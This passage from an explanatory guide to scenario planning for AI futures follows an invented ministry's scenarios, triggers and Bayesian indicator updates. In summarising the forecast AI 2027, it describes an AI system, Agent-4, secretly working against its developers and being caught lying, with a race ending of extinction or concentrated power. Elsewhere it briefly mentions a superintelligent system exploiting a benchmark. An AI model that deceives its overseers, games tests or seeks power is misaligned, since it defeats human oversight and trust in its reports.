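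At both companies, people decided which futures to keep. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors work at the companies, and the figures don't cover the workshops. Faster drafting weakens the argument for keeping the set small to save production time, but managers still have to read every scenario and test their plans against it.

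Many practitioners already use AI to develop scenarios. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to scenario development. When describing the benefits, 39% of users mentioned saving time, but 12% mentioned new ideas and 10% better scenario development. Many respondents worried about invented facts and bias. The sample came from three professional networks, so it may not represent the whole field.

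Tests of story writing give some support to the doubt about whether language models can supply new ideas. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories people had posted on an online writing forum with stories ten language models wrote from the same prompts. The human stories were consistently less similar to one another than the models' stories were. The leading commercial models could imitate a human story well, but their stories still lacked the variety of the human ones. A team that asks one model for four scenarios may therefore get four that are well written but very similar.

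Consistency may suffer too. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored higher for coherence and were also harder to predict word by word. Both experiments used fiction, and neither tested scenarios for a real decision, so they give a reason for caution but don't prove that such scenarios have the same problems.

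Experiments with material closer to scenario planning suggest something similar. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) generated 8,356 short scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Workers rated 450 of them, averaging 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. A language model rated the whole collection, averaging 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality. The averages cover different numbers of scenarios, but both the workers and the model rated plausibility higher than originality. The model also rated plausibility higher than the workers did, so a team shouldn't let a model make that judgement alone.

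Using several models may add variety if the models differ enough. *Reasoning Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested 14 models on financial scenarios and found that models from Meta's Llama family had similar patterns of scores, while DeepSeek's R1, which its developers had trained differently, had a different one. Models that score differently may still write similar scenarios, and newer models have replaced most of the models tested. Still, three models from one company are probably a poor substitute for three independent writers.

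The ministry can avoid part of the problem by choosing its four combinations before it asks a model to write the drafts. An official who hasn't seen the combinations can then read each draft and write down the state of each driver. If the official marks adoption as broad in the draft of Stall, the model didn't follow its instructions or the draft is unclear.

### How to recognise a poor set

In some scenario sets, the writers believe in one future and include the others for show. The favoured future has dates, causes and most of the pages, while each of the others depends on somebody making an obvious mistake. Wack's team openly did something similar with its three "miracles". If the writers don't disclose this, readers will think they have tested their plan against several serious futures when they have tested it against only one.

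Unum's workshop included an exercise that helps prevent this. The planners gave each group cards that stated the opposite of the company's assumptions, and the group had to find a believable sequence of events that would lead to what the cards described. If nobody can find such a sequence for a scenario, the team should drop the scenario or explain why it is in the set.

Other sets contain four stories with the same ending. The ministry's officials could write about a chip shortage, a court case, a strike and a highly capable new model, and end every story with continued progress, expanding investment, light limits and broad adoption. The plots would differ, but the number of drivers that differ between any two stories would be zero.

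Even a set with high counts can fail if the user would do the same thing in every scenario. The officials should write next to each scenario what they would do about the other ten centres in January 2031. If they write "build them" four times, either their plan is very robust or they have left out a future in which it would do badly. They should look for that future first in the list of dropped combinations.

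## Writing the branches and their triggers

The ministry's four chosen combinations describe only the end of 2030. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both describe an end state but not the events that lead to it. They cite an older definition by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in which a scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. The ministry needs such a sequence so that an official in 2028 can look for events that should come before each 2030 outcome.

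### Working back from the end state

The writer starts with something that must be true at the end, asks what must have happened shortly before, and repeats the question until the answer is an event that could follow from the present. Regulated growth is a good place to start because the ministry's scores don't explain that scenario's binding limits on training. All events and dates in the ministry's paths are invented.

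1. On 31 December 2030, American companies need the government's permission to train very large models.
2. An agency must exist to grant that permission. The officials allow a year to set it up, so the President has to sign the law by the end of 2029.
3. Congress takes about nine months to pass the law, so a member has to introduce the bill by the end of March 2029.
4. Congress needs a reason to act. The writer chooses an incident in January 2029, when AI agents cut off payments at several American banks for two days.

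The dates for the bill and the signature are the latest that still lead to the end state. If nobody has introduced a bill by spring 2029, Regulated growth has become much less likely, and the ministry knows this almost two years before it decides on the second ten centres.

By working backwards, the writer finds the events that an ending requires, but those events may not be enough to cause it. So the writer also reads the path forwards and asks whether each event would lead to the next. After a two-day outage, for example, Congress might only tighten the rules for banks. The path is more believable if investigators find that the agents ran on a model so large that its developer couldn't explain what they did.

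Dates can expose problems that the consistency test misses. Unregulated acceleration passed the test only because the officials assumed that Congress would not react in time. If AI already beat top experts in 2027, Congress would have three years to react, and the assumption would look weak. The path must therefore place the acceleration in 2029 or 2030. Stall must start early because data centres take two to four years to build, so in 2030 companies would still be paying for many of the buildings they had begun in 2028. For spending to fall below its 2026 level, they would have to begin no new ones after about the end of 2028.

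A path can also contradict itself in the middle and still end correctly. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' model of Shell's situation, the oil cartel is united when it imposes the embargo and just before it splits, so each event is possible when it happens. After the split, however, a divided cartel is enforcing an embargo, which makes no sense. Abdelwahed and colleagues prevent this with a rule that applies at every step. The ministry's writer should check for similar contradictions, such as a company that trains a record-breaking model without a permit while the permit law is in force.

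Events that don't happen may need an explanation too. When a CFG scenario had no powerful open-weight models, its writers explained why. In Unregulated acceleration, no permit law passes. The ministry's writer explains this by having the permit bill fail by a few votes in December 2029, with a new one still in committee when 2030 ends.

### Where the paths part

With the four paths side by side, the writer looks for the last event that any two of them share. CFG used the same opening text for several of its scenarios until a distinctive event separated them. The ministry's paths have three branching points:

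| When | What happens | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Customers and investors lose patience with AI, and companies stop starting data centres | Outside event | Stall leaves the other three |
| December 2029 | Congress votes on training permits | Decision | A yes leads to Regulated growth |
| Early 2030 | AI systems begin to speed up AI research sharply, or they don't | Outside event | Unregulated acceleration and Present course separate |

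The bank incident of January 2029 happens in every path except Stall, so the ministry can't use it to distinguish among the other three.

A decision has known decision-makers, public positions and often a date. The ministry can ask a forecaster for the probability of a yes vote, and people who care about the result can try to persuade members of Congress. Nobody controls an outside event, so the ministry has to watch for it with measurements. The fall in investment counts as an outside event because no company decides the total, even though each sets its own budget. Abdelwahed and colleagues draw a similar line between actions and "happenings", which no agent performs. In their Shell example, the embargo is an action by the cartel and the cartel's split is a happening.

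Outside critics may find branches that the drivers don't produce. CFG first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Its experts suggested that the two countries might avoid direct conflict and remain in a long standoff. CFG kept both endings because they raise different questions for policymakers.

### AI 2027: one storyline, two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known AI scenarios, has a single branching point. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and began again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

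By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. The company's researchers find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. In October, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press, and the government joins OpenBrain's leaders in an oversight committee. The committee can restrict Agent-4 or preserve the company's two-month lead over its Chinese rival.

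In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a weaker system whose reasoning they can read. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarise the possible outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked instead what would be most likely to leave people in control. They say they recommend neither ending, although they consider slowing down the better choice. They describe their goal as predictive accuracy, but the story's timeline was only one of those they considered plausible. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for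 artificial general intelligence, their median estimates were later, and they thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story.

A reader who gives each ending a 50% chance has therefore misunderstood them. The slowdown ending had to reach a particular outcome, which makes it easy to include convenient events. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as extremely dangerous, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Wack's team also wrote a future that needed miracles, but they did so to discredit it, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant theirs as the most likely route to a better result.

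The vote is a good branching point in that two members could reverse it by changing sides, so a reader can see exactly whose decision matters. But it comes after two and a half years of shared story. Readers can check whether that part is on track by comparing its forecasts, such as a score of 80% on a test of computer use in early 2026, with later events, and this has begun to be possible. The comparison doesn't help them judge which ending is more likely, though, because both endings share those forecasts. The scenario also has no branch in which progress stalls in 2026.

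Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited such readers to write their own branch from the point where they first disagreed. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, later did this itself in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind. This changes a condition at the start of 2027, months before the committee exists.

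### AI 2040: a path that its authors recommend

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it is plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

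According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work.

If the two governments never sign such a deal, that would count against a prediction that they would, but it wouldn't show that the recommendation was bad. The plan does forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but nobody can check this if the governments act. A government that adopted the plan would also need to work backwards from 2040 to find the latest date on which a deal could still achieve the delay.

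A reader of the announcement, Tóth Csaba, objected that the plan seems to assume that political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028. He also thought it left out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. Whether or not he is right, a path written towards a desired ending needs this kind of criticism, because its writers have a reason to overlook the hardest step.

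### Five tests of a trigger

A branching point tells the ministry where two futures separate, and a trigger tells it when to act on that. A good trigger passes five tests:

- Observable: two people who look at the same source on the same day agree on whether it has happened.
- Dated: it has a deadline. "Investment will fall" is almost certain to come true eventually.
- Set in advance: the team writes down the threshold before the figures arrive, so nobody can move it afterwards.
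- Owned: a named person checks it and can call a meeting when it happens.
- Discriminating: it is much more likely in one branch than in another.

The owner should not be the party whose performance the trigger measures. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta specially tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard. The version it released to the public was substantially different.

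The café owner's trigger, more than two floors offered for sublet before the end of the year, passes the first four tests, but she hasn't checked the fifth. If companies that stay in their buildings often sublet three floors, her trigger will mislead her.

### Calculating what an indicator tells you

Suppose the ministry watches spending on computing by the four large buyers in its definition of driver B. It wants to know what to conclude if their combined spending falls for two successive quarters in 2028 or 2029. The officials give this a probability of 0.60 under Stall and 0.05 under Unregulated acceleration. These numbers and the others in this example are illustrative. Dividing 0.60 by 0.05 gives a likelihood ratio of 12, which means that the fall is twelve times as likely under Stall. Bayes' rule then updates the odds:

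odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If the officials had thought Unregulated acceleration three times as likely as Stall, the odds of Stall were 1 to 3. Multiplying by 12 gives 12 to 3, or 4 to 1. If these are the only two possible scenarios, the probability of Stall has risen from 25% to 80%.

The same result follows from counting 400 imaginary futures, of which 100 lead to Stall and 300 to Unregulated acceleration. Spending falls in 60 of the Stall futures and in 15 of the others. Stall therefore accounts for 60 of the 75 futures in which spending falls, or 80%. If spending doesn't fall, 40 Stall futures and 285 others remain, so the probability of Stall drops to about 12%.

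The ministry learns almost nothing from an indicator that is about equally likely in both scenarios. Suppose the probability that a leading company releases a new flagship model during the year is 0.90 under Stall and 0.95 under Unregulated acceleration. The ratio is about 0.95, so a release lowers the probability of Stall only from 25% to 24%. The release is therefore useless as a trigger, even if it gets wide press coverage. A year without a release would be more informative, because it is twice as likely under Stall and would raise the probability of Stall to 40%, but such a year is improbable in both scenarios.

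The 80% also depends on there being only two scenarios. Suppose the officials begin with 10% for Stall, 30% for Unregulated acceleration, 40% for Present course and 20% for Regulated growth, and put the chance of a fall at 0.10 in each of the last two. After the fall, Stall is still four times as likely as Unregulated acceleration, but its probability is only 44%. A team that won't assign probabilities to its scenarios can still use the ratio of the chances of a fall in two scenarios, since this requires only a judgement about the indicator within each one.

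The smaller of the two probabilities needs more care. If the chance of a fall under Unregulated acceleration were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the ratio would drop from 12 to 4 and the probability of Stall from 80% to 57%. Officials might easily underestimate the chance of a fall under Unregulated acceleration because companies buy chips in large, irregular batches.

Forecasters must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If chip makers report lower sales to the same four companies, that is largely the same news. Treating it as a second, independent indicator with a ratio of 12 would raise the probability of Stall to 98% based on hardly any new information.

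### Triggers for the ministry's four scenarios

The ministry decides to build ten centres in 2027 and to buy an option on the land for the other ten. It writes one trigger for each scenario and compares each scenario with the rival that the ministry most needs to rule out.

| Scenario | Trigger | Owner | Probability in this scenario and in the rival | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | The four companies' combined capital spending falls for two successive quarters in 2028 or 2029 | Budget officer | 0.60; 0.10 in Present course | Consider giving up the land |
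| Regulated growth | Both houses of Congress pass a bill on training permits by 31 December 2029 | Labour attaché in Washington | 0.90; 0.05 in Present course | Plan courses for steady demand |
| Unregulated acceleration | AI beats a top expert in at least 60 of the 100 test projects in June 2030 | Head of research | 0.70; 0.10 in Present course | Decide on the second ten in September 2030 and rewrite the courses |
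| Present course | None of the other triggers has occurred by 30 June 2030 | Deputy minister | 0.77; 0.27 in Unregulated acceleration | Keep the January 2031 date |

The ratio for the Stall trigger is 12 against Unregulated acceleration but only 6 against Present course, so the ministry has to state which branch it is comparing Stall with. Spending could fall from a high level and still be above its 2026 level, so the action is to consider giving up the land rather than to sell it at once.

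Present course has no distinctive event, so its trigger is that none of the other three triggers has occurred. Its probability of 0.77 is the product of the chances that each of those three does not occur (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90), treating them as independent. The same calculation for Unregulated acceleration, with a 0.05 chance each for the fall in spending and the bill, gives 0.27. The ratio is just under 3, so the absence of the other triggers is only moderate evidence for Present course over Unregulated acceleration.

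Earlier signs are usually weaker. A congressional committee might approve the permit bill months before the final vote, with a probability of 0.95 in Regulated growth and 0.40 in Present course, a ratio of only about 2.4. The ministry can respond to such a sign with a cheap step, like asking the architects to keep their plans up to date, and wait for the vote before it spends much.

None of these triggers measures what happens to clerks. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour policy can respond to observed effects such as displacement if the government has already built the capacity to respond. The ministry could add a trigger based on vacancies for junior office staff, which would also help show whether firms are using AI to assist clerks or to replace them. The threshold would have to be high. The appliedAI Institute cites falls of 6–20% since late 2022 in the employment of young workers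 in the most exposed jobs, so a further fall of a few per cent could happen in any of the scenarios.

### Triggers that organisations have published

Either of Sarma and colleagues' two triggers would make a plan that assumes a distant AGI hard to defend, so both should distinguish well between the branches. But they are harder to observe. The software trigger requires AI systems to complete projects of several weeks on their own, without specifying how often they must succeed or who chooses the projects. A company could announce one success while an independent tester found nine failures in ten attempts.

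Whether the research trigger (more than 50% of AI research substantially automated) has been met depends on what people count. The appliedAI Institute reports that Anthropic's coding tool writes about 90% of the company's code. Sarma and colleagues note that people still direct research strategy and come up with the new hypotheses. Anthropic has passed the threshold if people count lines of code, but it may be far from it if they count decisions about what to study. Neither trigger has a date or an owner, so each government would have to add them.

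Later in the same report, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They add that people disagree about what it means when AI reaches a threshold, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee.

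That is a good argument against automatic responses but a weaker one against triggers. If no government had committed to act when AI passed an examination, it is not surprising that none did. A trigger that only requires a meeting within two weeks leaves room for judgement and still prevents officials from ignoring the event.

When one of the appliedAI Institute's triggers occurs, the institute reviews the evidence within two weeks, reassesses the driver and revises the probabilities of its three projections. It publishes an update if any of them changes by more than five percentage points. For seven of its eight types of trigger event, it states in advance which projection should become more likely, though not by how much. The exception is geopolitical disruption, where the direction depends on the context. One trigger requires AI systems to score above 90% on three tests, including GAIA,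 where that threshold is just below the 92% that people score. Another requires several AI companies to report that AI writes most of their code, and Anthropic had already done so.

### When the instrument runs out

Another of the institute's triggers is a METR time horizon of more than 24 hours. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's headline figure uses 50%, but the institute doesn't say which rate it means. A more serious problem is that the trigger is above the range METR can reliably measure. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

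METR can locate the point of 50% success only if it has tasks that the system often fails. If its longest tasks take 16 hours, a system that can manage 20-hour tasks and one that can manage 200-hour tasks would both complete nearly all of them and get almost the same results. A reading of "above 16 hours" might then have a probability of 0.95 in Unregulated acceleration and 0.90 in Present course, so an indicator that used to separate the two scenarios would be almost useless to the ministry. Officials waiting for a reliable reading of 24 hours could mistake its absence for slow progress.

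Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests frequently saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' level of about 90%. Many later models scored in the high 80s. Part of the rise may not have been real progress. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training.

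CFG estimated in advance the score at which its benchmark, RE-Bench, would stop being reliable. RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The theoretical maximum is about 2, but CFG expected the test to saturate before about 1.7. In its scenarios, only a superintelligent system exceeds that score, by exploiting the test. CFG didn't say what a government using RE-Bench should switch to once it saturates.

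The ministry names its substitutes in 2027, while the original instruments still work:

| Instrument | How it could fail | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Companies rent data centres instead of building them, so spending falls while computing power grows | Capital spending plus new rental commitments |
| Votes in Congress | A regulator introduces permits under an existing law, without a vote | The regulator's final published rule |
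| The 100 three-month projects | AI beats the top expert in nearly all of them, or a company has trained its system on them | Forty unpublished projects that each take a year |

The ministry also writes down when to switch tests. If AI beats the top expert in more than 95 of the 100 projects, the ministry stops using that test to measure further progress. The institute that runs the test should run the old and new sets of projects together at least once, so that officials can compare the scores. If neither set produces a reliable result by the deadline, the head of research calls the meeting anyway.

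The year-long projects need the most preparation. A human expert has to finish each one before anyone can compare the result with an AI system's, so the institute must commission them by 2028 to have them ready with time to spare for the June 2030 test.

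## Deciding whether to rank the scenarios at all

The ministry now has four scenarios with dated paths and triggers, and people who read them will want to know which one officials expect. The ministry could call all four plausible and decline to rank them, put them in order with labels such as "more plausible", or give each one a probability.

Practitioners have disagreed since the 1970s about whether to rank scenarios. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, recounts that in 2014 Ramírez and Selin traced the dispute to three broader ones: whether scenarios should use numbers or words, whether anyone can predict the future, and whether scenario work is a science or an art. People's views on these questions largely determine which side they take. Ramírez and Selin thought practitioners should look for ways to combine plausibility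 and probability instead of choosing between them.

### Shell's reasons for refusing

Shell avoided probabilities in its scenario work in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, it did so because probabilities assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Shell's planners looked many years ahead and expected developments that nobody had yet imagined, so they could not list every outcome. If the ministry gave its four scenarios percentages that summed to 100, it would be claiming that none of the other 20 combinations could happen.

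Shell also worried about how people would use probabilities. Derbyshire relays the recollection of Michael Jefferson, Shell's former chief economist, that probabilities dominated the discussion and people lost interest in examining unlikely futures, even those that could do great damage. This is one insider's account, and it doesn't compare managers who had probabilities with managers who didn't. Shell was also more firmly opposed to assigning probabilities than to ranking scenarios, since Wack's team called one family of its 1972 scenarios the most likely outcome.

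The British Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five 2026 scenarios, which it says are not mutually exclusive. The real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. The office doesn't give this overlap as its reason, but it would be a good one. Britain could have the limited adoption of Slow Burn until 2028 and the unemployment of Transformation Economy in 2030. If someone had given Slow Burn a 30% chance, nobody could say whether it had happened, so the 30% would have no clear meaning.

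Careful definitions solve part of this problem. The ministry's thresholds assign every outcome to exactly one of 24 combinations, so the ministry could give its four scenarios probabilities and group the remaining combinations under "other". The British office could ask which of its futures 2030 will most resemble, since only one can be the closest match.

Neither solution stops people from planning only for the favourite. In the ministry's earlier illustration, Present course had a probability of 40%, so a planner who prepared only for it would be unprepared in six cases out of ten. This is obvious on reflection, but Jefferson's account suggests that busy managers may overlook it. When scenarios are unranked, readers can still choose a favourite themselves, as they often do with the middle scenario of three. Climate researchers have argued about whether to rank scenarios for more than twenty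 years.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

The IPCC published its forty emissions scenarios in 2000 without probabilities and described them all as equally sound. In 2001 the IPCC used them to project global warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. A government designing sea walls couldn't tell from this range whether 5.8 °C was a remote possibility or about as likely as 3 °C.

That May, Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature*. He argued that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and that if the experts who wrote the scenarios didn't provide them, people with less knowledge would guess them.

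Assuming that all the scenarios are equally likely isn't neutral, even though it's an obvious guess. Suppose a team writes three scenarios with high emissions and one with low emissions. A reader who weights them equally gives high emissions a 75% chance, only because the team wrote more scenarios with high emissions.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. They argued that probability in the natural sciences depends on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and that nobody can repeat the future of a society. Each future also depends on a long chain of social and technical developments, which analysts can't vary independently. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that experts' subjective probabilities would hide the uncertainty behind opinions that looked more reliable than they were.

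A probability can express a degree of belief, so the objection that scenarios can't be repeated is weaker than it looks. Forecasters regularly give probabilities for elections that will happen only once. The objection that experts' probabilities are unreliable is harder to answer, since it will be decades before anyone can check a probability for emissions in 2100. Emissions also depend on what governments do after reading the scenarios, so forecasters have to say which policies they are assuming.

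In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith reviewed research on judgement and argued against detailed storylines. Adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable to most people, although it makes the story less probable. It also makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. Detailed scenarios would therefore make people overconfident, which is the opposite of what their makers intended. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to start from the quantity that matters to a decision, such as emissions in a certain year, and look for the different ways it could turn out high or low. Analysts can then assign probabilities to ranges of emissions instead of to stories.

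A later set of climate scenarios seemed to confirm Schneider's fear. Around 2011, climate modellers adopted four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, again without likelihoods. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. It assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy, and its emissions were near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios available at the time. Yet many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without further action.

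In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the use of RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, as "business as usual". They said it would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which would take more coal than some estimates of the recoverable supply. They thought current policies would lead to roughly 3 °C of warming, compared with nearly 5 °C in RCP8.5, and asked researchers to be clear about which scenarios were likely. Other researchers defended RCP8.5 that year because its cumulative emissions since 2005 had matched actual emissions.

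The IPCC's 2021 report assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, but one chapter noted that the likelihood of emissions as high as in RCP8.5 was considered low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate models, have since set their highest emissions pathway below RCP8.5. They consider emissions as high as in RCP8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends.

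The RCP8.5 case shows that readers supply their own likelihoods when none are given. It is weaker evidence that the missing likelihoods caused the misreading. Researchers needed a future without climate policy to compare with futures that had one, and RCP8.5 was available. A very warm future also makes the effects of warming easier to detect in a model. Researchers might have used RCP8.5 just as often if it had been labeled "unlikely", although fewer journalists would have called it business as usual.

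A likelihood label can also go out of date. RCP8.5 looked more believable in 2011, before solar power became cheap, than it did in 2020. Whoever labels a scenario should therefore date the label and record what evidence would change it.

### Grading scenarios without probabilities

Some researchers want to distinguish between scenarios without claiming to know their probabilities. In 2013, Arnim Wiek and colleagues proposed "plausibility indications", or evidence that the parts of a scenario could occur. An analyst asks, for example, whether something similar has happened before, whether it is happening elsewhere now, or whether someone has at least shown that it is possible in principle.

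The ministry could apply this to two of its scenarios. Regulated growth requires the American government to make companies get permission before training very large models. It already requires permission to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor, so there are close precedents. Unregulated acceleration requires AI to speed up AI research until systems beat top experts in nearly all the test projects. AI already helps researchers write code, but no technology has sped up its own development that much. Regulated growth therefore has the stronger indications.

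A critic can easily check these indications, but they favour futures that resemble the past. Another licensing system could have many precedents and still be unlikely because Congress doesn't want one, while an unprecedented event may be likely if every trend points towards it.

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle began developing a different scale, called potential surprise, in the late 1930s. Derbyshire explains that people using it ask how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred while they still saw the world as they do now. Scores range from zero for an outcome that seems perfectly possible to a maximum for one that seems impossible. Shackle wrote to Jefferson at Shell that there was an "essential unity" between his theory and Shell's scenarios.

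Potential surprise values don't have to sum to one, which matters when someone thinks of a new scenario. Suppose a critic persuades the ministry to add a fifth scenario, in which the American government takes over the leading AI companies. The numbers below are illustrative, with surprise on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Scenario | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
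|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 40% | 34% | 0 | 0 |
| Unregulated acceleration | 30% | 25.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Regulated growth | 20% | 17% | 3 | 3 |
| Stall | 10% | 8.5% | 5 | 5 |
| Government takeover | | 15% | | 4 |

The officials have learned nothing new about Stall, but adding the takeover forces them to lower its probability. Stall's surprise score stays the same. Shackle objected to having to lower the probability because he believed that thinking of another possibility doesn't make the earlier ones less possible.

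The usual answer is to reserve some probability for "anything else" from the start and take the 15% from there. Shackle called this an "insidious fallacy", holding that people who add such a category are only admitting that they have no basis for thinking their list complete. His criticism is fair when someone has made up the figure, but a forecaster with records of many earlier lists could count how often the real outcome was missing from them and use that as a rough guide to how much probability to reserve.

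Shackle also described how to decide using these scores. For each plan, the decision-maker identifies the gain and the loss that stand out most, given their size and how surprising they would be. With a contract for twenty centres, the loss might be the half-empty buildings in Stall and the gain the early capacity in Unregulated acceleration. The decision-maker then compares this pair with the pair for building ten and chooses according to their appetite for uncertainty.

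The method draws attention to serious outcomes that people might ignore if they saw only a low probability. But it can underestimate the combined risk to a ministry when many small things could go wrong. In Shackle's theory, the surprise of "one or another of these events" equals the surprise of the least surprising one. If a plan could fail in ten separate ways, each with a surprise score of 7, then failure of any kind also scores 7. If the failures were instead independent and each had a 5% probability, the probability of at least one would be about 40%.

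### Whether people hear "plausible" as "probable"

Calling every scenario "plausible" keeps likelihood out only if readers understand the word differently from "probable". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this online with 264 native English speakers who had degrees. Each participant saw diagrams of the causes that could raise or lower monthly Covid-19 deaths in England and the median British house price, along with the real figures for August 2021. They then gave a high and a low value of each for a date in 2022. One group was asked for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" values.

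The table has the average gap between the high and low values, rounded. Some participants saw a simple diagram and others a complex one.

| Word in the question | House price, simple | House price, complex | Deaths, simple | Deaths, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 | 4,000 | 10,700 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 | 39,900 | 10,100 |

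"Surprising" clearly widened the range for house prices. The result for deaths is less convincing. The largest average came from the people with the simple diagram, whose answers varied so much that a few enormous ones probably produced most of it. With the complex diagram, "surprising" gave about twice the range of "probable" but no wider a range than "plausible".

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people interpret "plausible" and "probable" similarly. They found no significant difference between the two words for deaths, but for house prices the range was somewhat wider with "plausible" (p = 0.039 on a one-sided test). When participants rated eleven statements about what their word meant, those in the "plausible" group tended to separate being likely from having a compelling story, so they recognised a difference even though it had little effect on their numbers.

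If readers do hear "plausible" as "probable", a ministry that calls four scenarios plausible may leave them thinking that all four are fairly likely, so it should say whether it means that. The wording also matters while the team is developing the scenarios, because asking for extreme but plausible outcomes may produce cautious ones. When the ministry's writers decide how low adoption should be in Stall, they could ask for a figure that would surprise them. The experiment supports this advice only in part, because its participants were not experts, worked alone for about 20 minutes and estimated single figures, whereas a scenario team discusses whole futures for days.

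### Probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, accurate forecasters and members of the public. In 2025 it asked the panel about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe their own versions of the three:

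- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or even days.

An ability counts only if an AI system is as cheap and reliable as a person. Whether firms actually use the system doesn't matter.

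The expert panelists' averages in 2025 were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented these figures as the chances of each scenario, but the institute changed the wording after a reader objected. In the corrected version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

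The two statements can mean different things. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate". Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that "rapid" will be the most popular choice.

Asking for the best match overcomes Shell's objection and the overlap between the British futures, because every outcome must be closest to one of the three. But it makes the categories very broad. "Slow" has to include a complete halt, and "rapid" has to include superintelligence, although a government would prepare very differently for those extremes. "Slow" also includes abilities that AI was close to having in early 2026, when METR found that it could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, and the category doesn't require AI to match humans on cost or reliability.

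Karger and colleagues asked respondents directly for their own probabilities. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. This figure is more recent, but it doesn't show that opinion had shifted towards slow progress since 2025, because the respondents and the question were both different.

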